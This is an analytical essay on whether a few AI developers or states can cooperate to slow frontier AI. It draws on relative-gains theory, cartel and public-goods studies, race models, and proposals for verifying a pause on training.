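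In the six-actor example, suppose research costs 10 to do and publish but brings in recruits and customers worth 7. The net cost is 3, and k falls from 3 to 1. Amodei is describing his own company's success, and work that gives rivals valuable technical knowledge may not bring the same benefits. Still, a company keeps the recruits it attracts, so it has a reason to pursue them whatever its rivals do.

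Restraint is harder for a company to justify when it acts alone. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he added that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

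The six-week delay probably postpones the arrival of dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research and its rivals' work continue during the delay.

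Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. Lifland expects that, if the company keeps this up throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Repeated delays to the use of AI in research therefore seem to slow progress more than one longer delay to training does.

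An extra 2 or 3 days is a public good, and Anthropic gets only part of the benefit while bearing all the harm of falling behind. Its share of that benefit alone would hardly pass Olson's test. But better security and alignment also benefit Anthropic directly, by making its model harder to steal and less likely to cause an accident. The company may have passed the test for those reasons, in which case we can infer little from its decision about whether it would accept a longer delay for everyone's sake.

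Anthropic may also have lost less than six weeks of progress to the delay. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time and computing power on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay is weaker evidence that a developer will restrain itself unilaterally.

Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, suggests why a developer might refuse to stop completely. Suppose it thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if it leads, but only a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make the world less safe by its own estimate, so it would not be worthwhile even if the developer lost nothing else by stopping. The argument is valid if the developer is right about its rivals, but several developers can each believe that AI would turn out best if they led, and most of them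 must be wrong.

### Acting first so that others follow

A developer that would lose by acting alone might still gain if others followed. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes the others to match it. He thinks it works best for the leading company, though being ahead also speeds up the field.

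Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that stays ahead to set an example also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner. He thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low to make up for this, and points out that by Amodei's own account a company can also set an example from second place. His objections count against the idea that a safety-minded company has to lead, but not against the delay, which gives up some of the lead.

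In the six-actor example, whether an actor should expect to gain from restraint depends on how likely others are to follow. At a cost of 10, an actor loses 6 if it restrains itself alone and gains 2 if two others join. If either both join or neither does, it must be more than 75 per cent sure that they will join to expect a gain. At a cost of 22, it gains only if all five others join, and it must be more than 90 per cent sure that they will.

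A trial period makes the first move much less risky. If the actor can stop after bearing a tenth of the loss, it risks 0.6 instead of 6. At a cost of 10, moving first is then worthwhile if there is at least a 24 per cent chance that the others will follow. Lifland's preferred plan is similar. Developers would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that they were serious, and governments would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

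There is more evidence that AI developers copy a rival's popular safety practices than that they slow down when a rival does. Several developers can attract job candidates by adopting the same safety practice, but when one slows down, the others can gain an advantage by continuing.

The ozone case is mixed. After the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, the European Community refused to follow and relied on voluntary codes, and Europe overtook the United States as the main source of emissions. But the ban gave American producers a reason to look for substitutes and left them with less to lose from international rules, and by 1986 DuPont supported an international freeze. The ban helped bring about an agreement, but that took nine years, and AI developers that are only months apart would need their rivals to respond much sooner.

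## Weighing the prize for being ahead

A developer that slows down alone gives up sales and loses ground to its rivals. How much the lost ground matters depends partly on how many rivals there are. If there are only two developers, a month's delay by one gives the other a month's gain on its only rival. The same delay in a group of six gives each of the other five a month's gain on the developer that slowed, but leaves them where they were against one another. A lead over one of five rivals is usually worth less than a lead over the only one, so a small group can give each actor more reason to race.

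### Why an actor might refuse a deal that benefits it

In the 1980s many scholars argued that states could cooperate if they were able to detect and punish cheating. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, objected that a state may refuse a deal even if nobody cheats. No world government protects states from one another, so a partner that gains more today may be a stronger enemy tomorrow. A state will therefore give up "large absolute gains" if it expects its partner to gain more.

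Grieco put this into a formula. If a state gets V from a deal, its partner gets W, and r measures how much the state minds a gap between them, the deal is worth this much to it:

V − r(W − V)

In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) applies the formula to a deal that gives one state 25 and its partner 60, a gap of 35. If r is 0.7, the first state values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, and barely accepts. If r is 0.8, the value falls to −3 and the state refuses, even though it would have gained 25.

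Lieshout objects that Grieco leaves out what happens without the deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy would join an alliance even if its ally gained far more from it. Likewise, a government that values an unrestrained AI race at −10 should accept a pause that the formula values at −3.

Lieshout also expects states to care most about gaps when they are closely matched. A much stronger state can ignore a small gain by a weaker one, while two near-equals may see any gain by the other as a threat. He derives this from assumptions about how states behave, not from case studies. If he is right, the United States and China will find it harder to agree on restraint as the gap between their AI developers closes.

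### What turns a gap into a threat

Grieco's formula doesn't explain where r comes from. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in two articles, in 1991 and 1994, that this is what needs explaining. As *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) summarises him, states worry about relative gains because of the dangers they face, not because of a fixed preference. In Powell's 1991 model, it matters most whether the stronger state can use its advantage by fighting without losing too much.

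Suppose a deal gives A 4 and B 6, which puts B ahead by 2. If B could later use each unit of its advantage to take 3 from A, then A would gain 4 now and lose 6 later, so it should refuse. Grieco's formula gives the same result when r is 3. If B could do nothing with its advantage, r would be 0 and A should accept.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, adds a second condition. Relative gains block a deal only if B cannot promise to leave its advantage unused and the two also cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance. In the example, B could give 1 to A, leaving both with 5. In 1993, Grieco had answered an earlier version of this point by writing that states can and sometimes do receive unequal gains, and he thought it implausible that they would routinely bargain the problem away. Fearon objects that this doesn't explain why they can't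 bargain it away. One possibility is that they are very averse to risk and don't know in advance who will gain more.

That possibility fits an AI pause well. A pause might favour the United States, because it has more chips, or China, because it would have time to build its own. Even if both governments expected a pause to leave the balance unchanged on average, each might prefer to keep racing rather than risk falling behind during a pause.

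A lasting shift in power also weakens the usual remedy for cheating. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, A can punish B for defecting by defecting in the next round. But if defecting makes B much stronger, A's punishment may no longer hurt B. In the extreme case, as the 2024 post points out, one side can eliminate the other and there is no next round, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

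The historical evidence for Grieco's claim is weaker than its logic. Grieco studied talks between the United States and the European Community on trade barriers other than tariffs, and Michael Mastanduno did a similar study of American trade with Japan. Both found that governments bargained hard for advantage. But Fearon finds little evidence that these governments feared military threats or economic extortion, and Mastanduno wrote that their immediate concern was economic well-being. A government that might refuse a disappointing deal if it feared for its safety may still accept one when it wants more for its high-technology firms.

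Frontier AI looks more dangerous than trade barriers in this respect, at least between states. Anthropic and OpenAI can take each other's customers and staff, but neither can attack the other, and courts will enforce contracts between them. The United States and China could attack each other, and no court can enforce their agreements in the same way. The same technical lead can therefore justify a much higher r between the two governments than between the two companies.

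### Two, three and six actors

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that Grieco's problem, a concern for relative gains, impedes cooperation between two states but matters less when there are more. It also matters much less if the parties weren't in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, which suggests that it should hinder a common testing standard less than it would a pause.

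A calculation simpler than Snidal's model shows why having more actors can make cooperation easier. Suppose r is still 3 in the deal that gives A 4 and B 6, and A compares itself with the average of all the other actors. With only two actors, A falls 2 behind and values the deal at 4 − 6, or −2. With a third actor that gets nothing, the others average 3, so A is 1 ahead and values the deal at 4 + 3, or 7. With six actors, four of whom get nothing, the others average 1.2 and the value rises to 12.4. A still falls behind B, but both pull ahead of everyone else.

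Restraint lowers the risk for outsiders too, but this reasoning assumes that they get nothing from the deal. Suppose that each actor's restraint lowers its own payoff by 6 and raises every actor's payoff, including its own, by 5. If A and B restrain themselves, they each get 4 (10 − 6), while every outsider gets 10. The right-hand column shows what this is worth to A.

| Actors in total | A deal that benefits only A and B | Restraint by A and B that benefits everyone |
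|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | −5 |
| 6 | 12.4 | −10.4 |

More actors make the first kind of deal more attractive to A and the second kind less so. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, makes a similar criticism of Snidal. It describes his model as limited to two cooperating states and rejects his conclusions for public goods among many states that care about both absolute and relative gains.

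Bringing every actor into the agreement removes the gap, but each still has a reason to leave. If all the actors restrain themselves, a deserter saves 6 and loses the 5 that its own restraint was worth to it, so it gains 1. It also ends up 6 ahead of each of the others. With an r of 3, this lead is worth another 18. The total gain is 19 whether the group has two members or six, so a larger group doesn't reduce the temptation to leave a pause that everyone has joined.

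The average may also be the wrong comparison. The US government worries far more about China's AI programme than about France's, and an actor that cares about only one rival is in the top row of the table, however many others there are. Snidal acknowledged that relative gains could shape cooperation where a few states matter most. The relevant number is therefore how many rivals an actor fears will take the lead, which may be one even in a group of six.

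Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputes two other assumptions. He thinks states compare gains in percentages, and that new states mostly appear when an existing one breaks up. Suppose A and B each have an economy of 100, and a deal adds 5 to both, so each grows by 5 per cent. If B splits into two states of 50, and A makes the same deal with one of them, A still grows by 5 per cent but its partner grows by 10 per cent. Mosher finds that under these assumptions, relative gains can still inhibit cooperation in many conditions as the number of states rises.

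Only the first of Mosher's assumptions carries over easily to AI. If a small developer and a large one gain the same number of customers, the small one grows faster relative to its size, but few frontier developers formed when an older one broke up.

### What models of AI races add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is an early model of how competition affects the danger from AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety to build in, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1, and what each other team gets depends on the enmity between it and the winner, with 0 at full enmity and 0.5 at half enmity.

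Suppose the teams know one another's skill, enmity is full, and the leader's skill is 0.2 higher than the next team's. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. That would give it nearly a 30 per cent chance of a payoff of 1, instead of a certain 0. To remove the follower's incentive to overtake, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80 per cent. At half enmity the leader can choose 0.4, because the follower loses less if the leader wins.

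The table gives the average chance of disaster when each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Uninformed teams know neither their own skill nor anyone else's.

| Teams | Full enmity, uninformed | Full enmity, informed | Half enmity, uninformed | Half enmity, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 6 | 83% | 86% | 67% | 72% |

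In these cases two teams are safer than six, because more teams make the contest at the top closer and someone is more likely to cut safety to win it. The model holds enmity constant as the number of teams changes, so it doesn't test whether having fewer teams makes rivalry more intense. If two states feared each other's victory more than six companies did, the race between the states could be more dangerous. For example, two informed teams at full enmity face a 67 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 53 per cent for three informed teams at half enmity.

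The percentages depend on the assumption that skill and recklessness matter about equally. If skill varied more, leaders would more often be far enough ahead to take precautions without losing their lead. Each team also makes a single decision and cannot negotiate, so the model is better evidence about why an agreement might be needed than about whether anyone could reach one.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) finds that a race is usually riskier when each state knows only its own capability than when everyone knows everyone's. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. States that learn their rivals' capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. This is compatible with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding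 that information makes the race more dangerous, because they assumed the most decisive race possible, in which any lead wins for certain.

A state that overestimates its rival may also put too much into capability and too little into safety. During the Second World War, fear of a German atomic bomb drove the Allied programme, although Germany's was far behind. The United States and China might avoid that mistake by exchanging test results, but if the results showed that they were almost level, and both thought a small lead would be decisive, the exchange could make them less careful.

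The size of the gap also affects which actor takes the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a leader and a laggard that can each use a new technology before learning how to make it safe. When the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up. This result does not extend to highly hostile rivals with a capable laggard, which is a concern when applying the model to Washington and Beijing. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the 2026 work described earlier, also suggests that the laggard is a source of danger.

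In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for promising not to acquire the weapons.

A leader can persuade a rival to stop racing by sharing discoveries, even when offering money would fail. Suppose a leader is 12 months ahead and pays its rival to stop. Two years later the rival is 36 months behind and could hardly resume the race, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The rival can foresee this and will refuse the money. If the leader instead shares enough to keep the gap at 12 months, the rival can still threaten to resume, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. Stafford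 and Trager find that such agreements can hold even if neither party can monitor the other perfectly.

When the rewards for being first are high, rivals in their model can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A rival one month behind has a good chance of winning and would want a lot in return for giving that up. One five years behind poses so little threat that the leader doesn't need to offer it much.

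Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, argues instead that productive talks with China on AI safety are most likely when the United States has a large lead. This could be true of talks about shared dangers, where China has its own reasons to listen. The argument is less convincing for a deal in which China would stop, because a country with no prospect of catching up has little to offer in exchange.

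An AI pact modeled on the nuclear one would also need discoveries that the leader could share safely. Civilian reactors and bombs share some technology, and the overlap in AI is probably greater, since many methods that make a model more reliable also make it more capable. The United States is currently moving away from sharing by restricting China's access to chips. Medical applications or tools for defending software might be easier to share, but China would have to value them enough to stop competing in some areas of AI.

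### Does the first actor take most of the prize?

All these models include a reward for being ahead, and many public statements assume it is enormous. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2021 a commission set up by the US Congress concluded that the United States had to win the competition. Anthropic believes that American policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that such a lead by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". The company sells American models and is asking for tighter controls on its Chinese competitors, so it has both a commercial and a political interest in the argument.

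Yet Anthropic also rejects the idea that either side can win conclusively. It expects a continuing contest in which adoption matters as well as model capability. It argues that China could overcome the large advantage of building a model first by using nearly equal models faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

There have been many fast followers recently, including the open-weight models that Raschka found to be only months behind. Cloutier and colleagues argued that some of them can also compete for the leader's business. Anthropic counters that businesses have been slower to adopt China's open-weight models than closed frontier ones. Matching the leader's scores does not give a follower an equal share of the market, but the leader has not kept the whole market either.

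The value of being ahead depends first on how long the lead lasts. Suppose four companies share a market worth 100 a month, and the leader earns 40 while it is ahead and 25 once the others catch up. The lead is then worth an extra 15 a month, which adds up to 45 over three months or 1,800 over ten years. If racing for the lead costs a company 100, it loses money on a three-month lead and makes a large profit on a ten-year one.

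Even a small chance of a lasting lead can be the main reason to race. If a lead's value is proportional to how long it lasts, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it lasts ten years and a 95 per cent chance that it lasts three months, more than two-thirds of its expected value comes from the unlikely case. The short lead accounts for most of the value only if the chance of the long one is below about 2.4 per cent. Rivals catching up quickly is good evidence that most leads are short, but a company or government can accept that evidence and still want to race.

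How likely a lead is to last depends on whether it compounds. Anthropic argues that more computing power allows more experiments, which produce better methods, and that AI systems will increasingly do this research themselves. Suppose a developer is six months ahead. If its AI lets it advance 20 per cent faster than its rival, its lead grows by 2.4 months every year. If the rival instead advances 20 per cent faster by copying, the lead disappears in two and a half years.

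The gap between open and closed models has widened and narrowed since 2024, with little sign so far of compounding. Chinese developers have also stayed within months of the frontier despite America's large advantage in chips. Anthropic attributes this to loopholes in export controls and to distillation, and cites a projection that Huawei's output of computing power will fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027. If Anthropic is right, the gap in capability should widen as the United States closes the loopholes. A gap that stays at a few months would weaken the case for a lasting lead. The past may still be a poor guide, because AI did little of the research behind most of these models.

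A short lead might be enough for the leader to coerce the others. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A hostile government could have used the same model to look for flaws to exploit. Anthropic expects that a government could put such abilities to use within weeks, so a lead of a few months would leave time for an attack before the victim had equal tools. But a defender with early access can also remove flaws that an attacker would need, as Firefox's developers did.

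The United States once had a much more dramatic lead, as the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, but this did not give it control over its main rival. Even so, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin during that time. The early American arsenal was small, and using it would have meant a terrible war. China now has nuclear weapons, so an American lead in AI would have to neutralise them, or make China believe it could, before the United States could coerce China with threats of force that China could not answer.

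Whether the country that came second could still retaliate is a more specific test of the prospects for cooperation than claims about leadership. If that country would keep its deterrent and could repair its networks, it might lose money and influence but could still punish a rival that broke an agreement. If a rival with a few months' lead could take away its means of retaliation, the promise of later punishment would protect it very little, and it would have good reason to refuse a pause it couldn't verify from the first day.

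## Checking whether few actors are easier to watch and punish

The members of an agreement can deter cheating only if they would notice it in time and could make the cheat regret it. Oye's three objections to large numbers, which concern information, defectors and punishment, all bear on this.

### More to find out and more members who might cheat

Having more actors makes it harder to get the information needed to reach an agreement and to monitor it. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to work out what one opponent wanted. In 1914, governments had to identify the states that mattered, understand what each wanted and find terms that suited them all, which Oye considers far more difficult. Once an agreement exists, if every member checks on every other, two members need two monitoring programmes, six need 30 and twenty need 380.

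The chance of a breach also rises with the number of members. Suppose each member has a 5 per cent chance of cheating in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that none of n members cheats is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is about 10 per cent with two members, 26 per cent with six and 64 per cent with twenty.

A small group loses this advantage if its members are more tempted to cheat. Two members that each had a 14 per cent chance of cheating would be about as likely to produce a breach as six members at 5 per cent. There may also be more actors able to cheat than there are members. An agreement between the United States and China has two members, but there are three leading American developers and at least eight Chinese ones. If these eleven developers each had a 5 per cent chance of cheating and neither government could stop them, the chance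 of at least one breach would be 43 per cent.

A government that wants to comply may still struggle to control its own side. Oye observes that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon, even in return for a rival's concession.

Oye imagines a prisoner's dilemma with twenty suspects to show why punishment is hard to target in a large group. Any one confession could convict them all, so a prisoner who answers a confession with his own also hurts the eighteen who kept quiet, and they may then confess as well.

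Clear rules can limit this kind of collapse. During the Cold War, Japan and the members of NATO kept a common list of goods they would not sell to the Soviet Union. The list defined which exports counted as a breach, so members did not need to retaliate over other exports.

### How much the future has to matter

Economists have a simple model of how the threat of punishment holds a cartel together. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) gives its general form. Suppose n equal firms agree on a high price and share a total profit of Π a month, so each gets Π/n. A firm that secretly charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns Π for one month. The others then cut their prices, and nobody makes a profit again.

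Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next month's profit compared with this month's. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 100 next month is worth 90 now. Keeping the agreement is worth Π/n now, δΠ/n next month, δ²Π/n the month after and so on, which adds up to (Π/n)/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth Π. Cooperation therefore holds if

(Π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ Π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

For example, suppose the market earns 60 a month and δ is 0.8. If two firms split it, each gets 30 a month, so keeping the agreement is worth 150 to each and cheating is worth 60. If six firms split it, each gets 10 a month, so they cheat because keeping the agreement is worth only 50 to each, less than the 60 from cheating.

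The condition becomes stricter if the other firms take longer to notice cheating. If a cheat makes full profit for T months before they respond, δ^T must be at least 1 − 1/n. If they instead have a chance q of noticing each month, δ must be at least (n − 1)/(n − 1 + q). The table gives the weight that firms must put on the next month.

| Firms | Others notice after one month | Half a chance of noticing each month | Others notice after three months |
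|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Good monitoring can make up for a larger number of firms. Two firms that take four months to notice cheating need a weight of 0.84, slightly more than six firms that notice within a month.

Firms may also suspect cheating that didn't happen. A firm whose sales fall may not know whether customers are buying less or a rival has cut its price. If it starts a price war after every bad month, it loses profits even when no one cheated, but if it never responds, its rivals can cheat without being punished. AI developers would face a similar problem under a limit on computing power. If a rival's models suddenly improved, the rival might have broken the limit or found a better method.

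The model also leaves out lasting shifts in power that can weaken later punishment. If one of two firms could cheat and still earn 30 a month afterwards, as much as under the agreement, it would cheat however much it valued future earnings. Oye's example is a surprise attack, which resembles a single-round game because it changes the options in every later round.

More members make a cartel harder to hold together because they divide a fixed profit, but they can make cooperation on a public good easier to sustain. Take the earlier example, in which restraint costs an actor 10 and gives every actor 4. With three members, each gets 2 a round. A member that leaves gets 8 for one round and nothing after that, because the others stop too, so it stays if δ is at least 0.75. With six members, each gets 14 a round and one that leaves gets 20 once, so a δ of 0.3 is enough.

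This works only if the other five really would stop. The deserter might not believe they would, because they would still get 10 each by carrying on without it. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, studied agreements that have to enforce themselves, assuming that countries act rationally as a group as well as individually. He proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but the limit depends on the problem and ranges from fewer than three countries to 200 or more.

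In a model where members contribute repeatedly to a public good, Wang and Zudenkova (2014) find that adding members strengthens the incentive to cooperate in relatively small groups and weakens it in relatively large ones.

### Experiments with markets and public goods

In the laboratory, small numbers help cooperation most clearly in markets. In one common design, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total production rises. Suppose the price is 120 minus the total, and production costs nothing. Two firms earn most together if each makes 30 units, but if one does so, the other earns more by making 45. Each firm is doing the best it can given the other's output only when both make 40, which is the Nash equilibrium. Firms that together produce less than the equilibrium total are colluding to some extent.

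*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reports experiments on markets of this type with two, three, four and five firms. Some of the two-firm markets colluded. Markets with three firms tended to produce at the Nash level, while those with four or five never colluded and typically produced at or above it.

When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods, pairs slowly became more collusive with practice. But none of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and their average production stayed above the Nash level.

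*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes several similar results, including an experiment in which markets became more collusive when the number of firms fell from six to four, and again when it fell from four to two. Governments and AI companies can communicate, unlike the firms in that experiment, so four of them may cooperate more successfully than four of those firms did.

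Public goods experiments are less favourable to small groups. In each round, players receive tokens and decide how many to put in a group account. A token in the account pays every member something, but it pays the contributor less than keeping it would have. The group earns the most if everyone contributes all their tokens, yet each player earns more by keeping their own.

*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reports 87 of these experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Each student got 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. A token paid 1 cent if the student kept it, and usually paid every group member 0.3 or 0.75 cents if the student put it in the group account. Most students played for extra course credit, with several days between rounds.

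*Cooperation in small groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013) added groups of two and three. In each of ten rounds, 364 students received 20 tokens each, and the groups stayed the same throughout. The table shows the average share of tokens that players contributed in both studies. It leaves out pairs and trios at the low return, because a token that paid 0.3 to each of two or three people would be worth less to the group than one its owner kept.

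| Study | Group size | Each member gets 0.3 | Each member gets 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac and colleagues | 4 | 18% | 43% |
| | 10 | 26% | 44% |
| | 40 | 44% | 39% |
| | 100 | 40% | 38% |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 2 | – | 72% |
| | 3 | – | 55% |
| | 4 | 11% | 65% |
| | 8 | 23% | 49% |

At the low return, larger groups gave more in both studies. Absences may explain some of the difference in the first study, because the experimenters counted absent students as giving nothing. In later rounds, up to 60 per cent of decisions were missing in groups of four, compared with 35 to 45 per cent in groups of 100. But absences can't explain all of it, because groups of 40 that played for cash in a single sitting gave even more than those that played for credit.

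At the high return, group size made no discernible difference in the first study, while pairs did best in the second. All of Nosenzo and colleagues' high-return groups started by giving between 71 and 77 per cent. Giving then stayed fairly steady in pairs until the last round, but it fell in larger groups, and fell faster the larger the group was. One explanation is that many people give only while others do, so a single free rider can start a collapse, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. This is a small-scale version of Oye's argument about defectors. Groups of four were an exception, giving more than groups of three, though that difference could have been chance.

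The results differ partly because an extra firm leaves a smaller share of the profit for the others, whereas an extra player in a public-goods group makes each token help one more person. At the low return, a token creates 1.2 in total for a group of four and 2.4 for a group of eight, which may be why the larger groups gave more from the first round. At the high return, players gave a lot at the start, so larger groups had less room to give more, and their giving could fall further as cooperation decayed.

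*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) varied group size and each member's return separately. Larger groups provided the good less efficiently when each member's return fell as the group grew, but the number of members did not matter by itself. An agreement to share safety research resembles the public-goods experiments, because another member can use a discovery without taking anything from the rest. An agreement that preserves its members' lead over outsiders is closer to the market experiments, because each new member reduces the others' advantage.

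### What happened to real cartels

Real cartels have had much more at stake than students, and their number of members is a poor predictor of how long they last. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed dozens of studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed early and others lasted much longer. One of the studies, by Richard Posner, found that 52 per cent of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 per cent of larger ones. It included only 28 larger cartels, so the difference could easily be chance. Another study also found that larger cartels lasted longer, while others found no clear relationship or a weak one in the opposite direction.

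Outside help explains some of this. Connor (2011) found that cartels with support from a third party averaged 15.5 members, while those with no known third party averaged 4.7. In the studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, large cartels generally relied on an industry association or a government to organise them. Cartonboard makers, for example, sent their production and sales figures to Fides, a company in Zurich, which combined them and returned the totals. In theory, each member could follow the market without seeing its rivals' individual reports.

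The records may also give a misleading picture of small groups. Two or three firms can sometimes keep prices high without an agreement, so the easiest cases of cooperation may never appear as cartels. Large cartels may be more likely to get caught. A successful cartel can also keep weak firms in business, which increases its number of members.

Levenstein and Suslow's later study looked at how 81 international cartels worked. Authorities in the United States or the European Union had convicted all of them since 1990, so this study also leaves out cartels that escaped conviction. Levenstein and Suslow separated cartels that the authorities ended from those that fell apart through cheating, disagreement or new competition. They tested a theory that groups stop being small at five members, and found no significant effect.

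How the cartels handled deviations made more difference. Four-fifths exchanged information to monitor their members. A third had a plan for compensating firms that sold less than their share, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that ended the year well above its quota had to buy vitamins from the others. Only 19 per cent of the cartels punished a member, and these were more likely to break up. This suggests that threats work best when members don't have to carry them out. But punishment may not have caused the breakups, because a cartel in trouble has more reason to punish.

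### What an inspector could see

Frontier training is fairly easy to watch from outside because it needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a halt led by the United States and China. Governments would find the chips through supply records, electricity use, intelligence and inspections. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site.

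Under the limit of 16 chips, someone could still run many small experiments in secret, though not a large training run at today's scale. If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 chips would need about four years to reach the banned level, but only two weeks to reach the level that requires monitoring.

Inspectors inside a data centre would still have to work out what the chips were doing. At first, the proposal distinguishes training new models from running existing ones and gives inspectors continuing physical access. But a developer can run an existing model to answer customers or to help design its successor, and both can look similar from the outside. For instance, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research would be very hard to check by counting chips.

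Research on better training methods leaves even less to inspect. It may consist of a few people, some code and small experiments, so the proposal relies on interviews and whistleblowers as well as legal bans. Having only two or three members means inspectors have fewer companies to visit and can get to know each one better, but it doesn't make this research more visible.

Evaluators working inside the companies could see some of what outside inspectors miss. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access of the kind its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. He cited as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement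 without waiting for other companies.

This is practical with only a handful of companies. Three developers need three teams, and one organisation could run them all to the same standard. Like Fides, it could tell each company whether the others were complying without revealing how their models worked. But if that organisation became too friendly with the companies or missed a method of cheating, it could fail at all three. Having a second organisation repeat some of the checks would be safer.

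Embedded evaluators can report only on places they can enter. They might discover that a company's staff were using a new model too early, but not that its government had started a separate project elsewhere. Companies within one country can also accept the same evaluators more easily than rival governments. Amodei himself warned that verifying compliance by authoritarian states would be difficult, and those states would have their own reasons to distrust evaluators from an American organisation.

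### When each member is large

A missed breach matters more when each member controls a larger share of the field. Suppose all members have equal computing power, and a secret project is dangerous only if the cheaters together have at least a quarter of the total. That takes one cheater among two members, two among six, or five among twenty. The table again uses a 5 per cent chance of cheating for each member.

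| Members | Chance of any breach | Chance that cheats hold at least a quarter of the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 26% | 3% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.3% |

The group of two has the fewest breaches but by far the most dangerous ones. The figures for larger groups are probably too low, because one member's cheating can provoke others and a new discovery can tempt several to cheat at once. Even so, an inspector who catches nine breaches out of ten may be good enough for twenty small developers but not for two superpowers. Inspections should get more money per member in a group of two, which is affordable because there are so few members to check.

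Large members are also harder to punish without ending the agreement. If one of two members breaks a pause, the other can respond by resuming development, but that ends the pause. Three members are in much the same position in the example where a member gives up 10 by restraining itself and everyone gains 4, because if one leaves, the other two would lose by continuing to restrain themselves. A member may therefore prefer to overlook minor breaches, and a partner that expects this can keep committing them.

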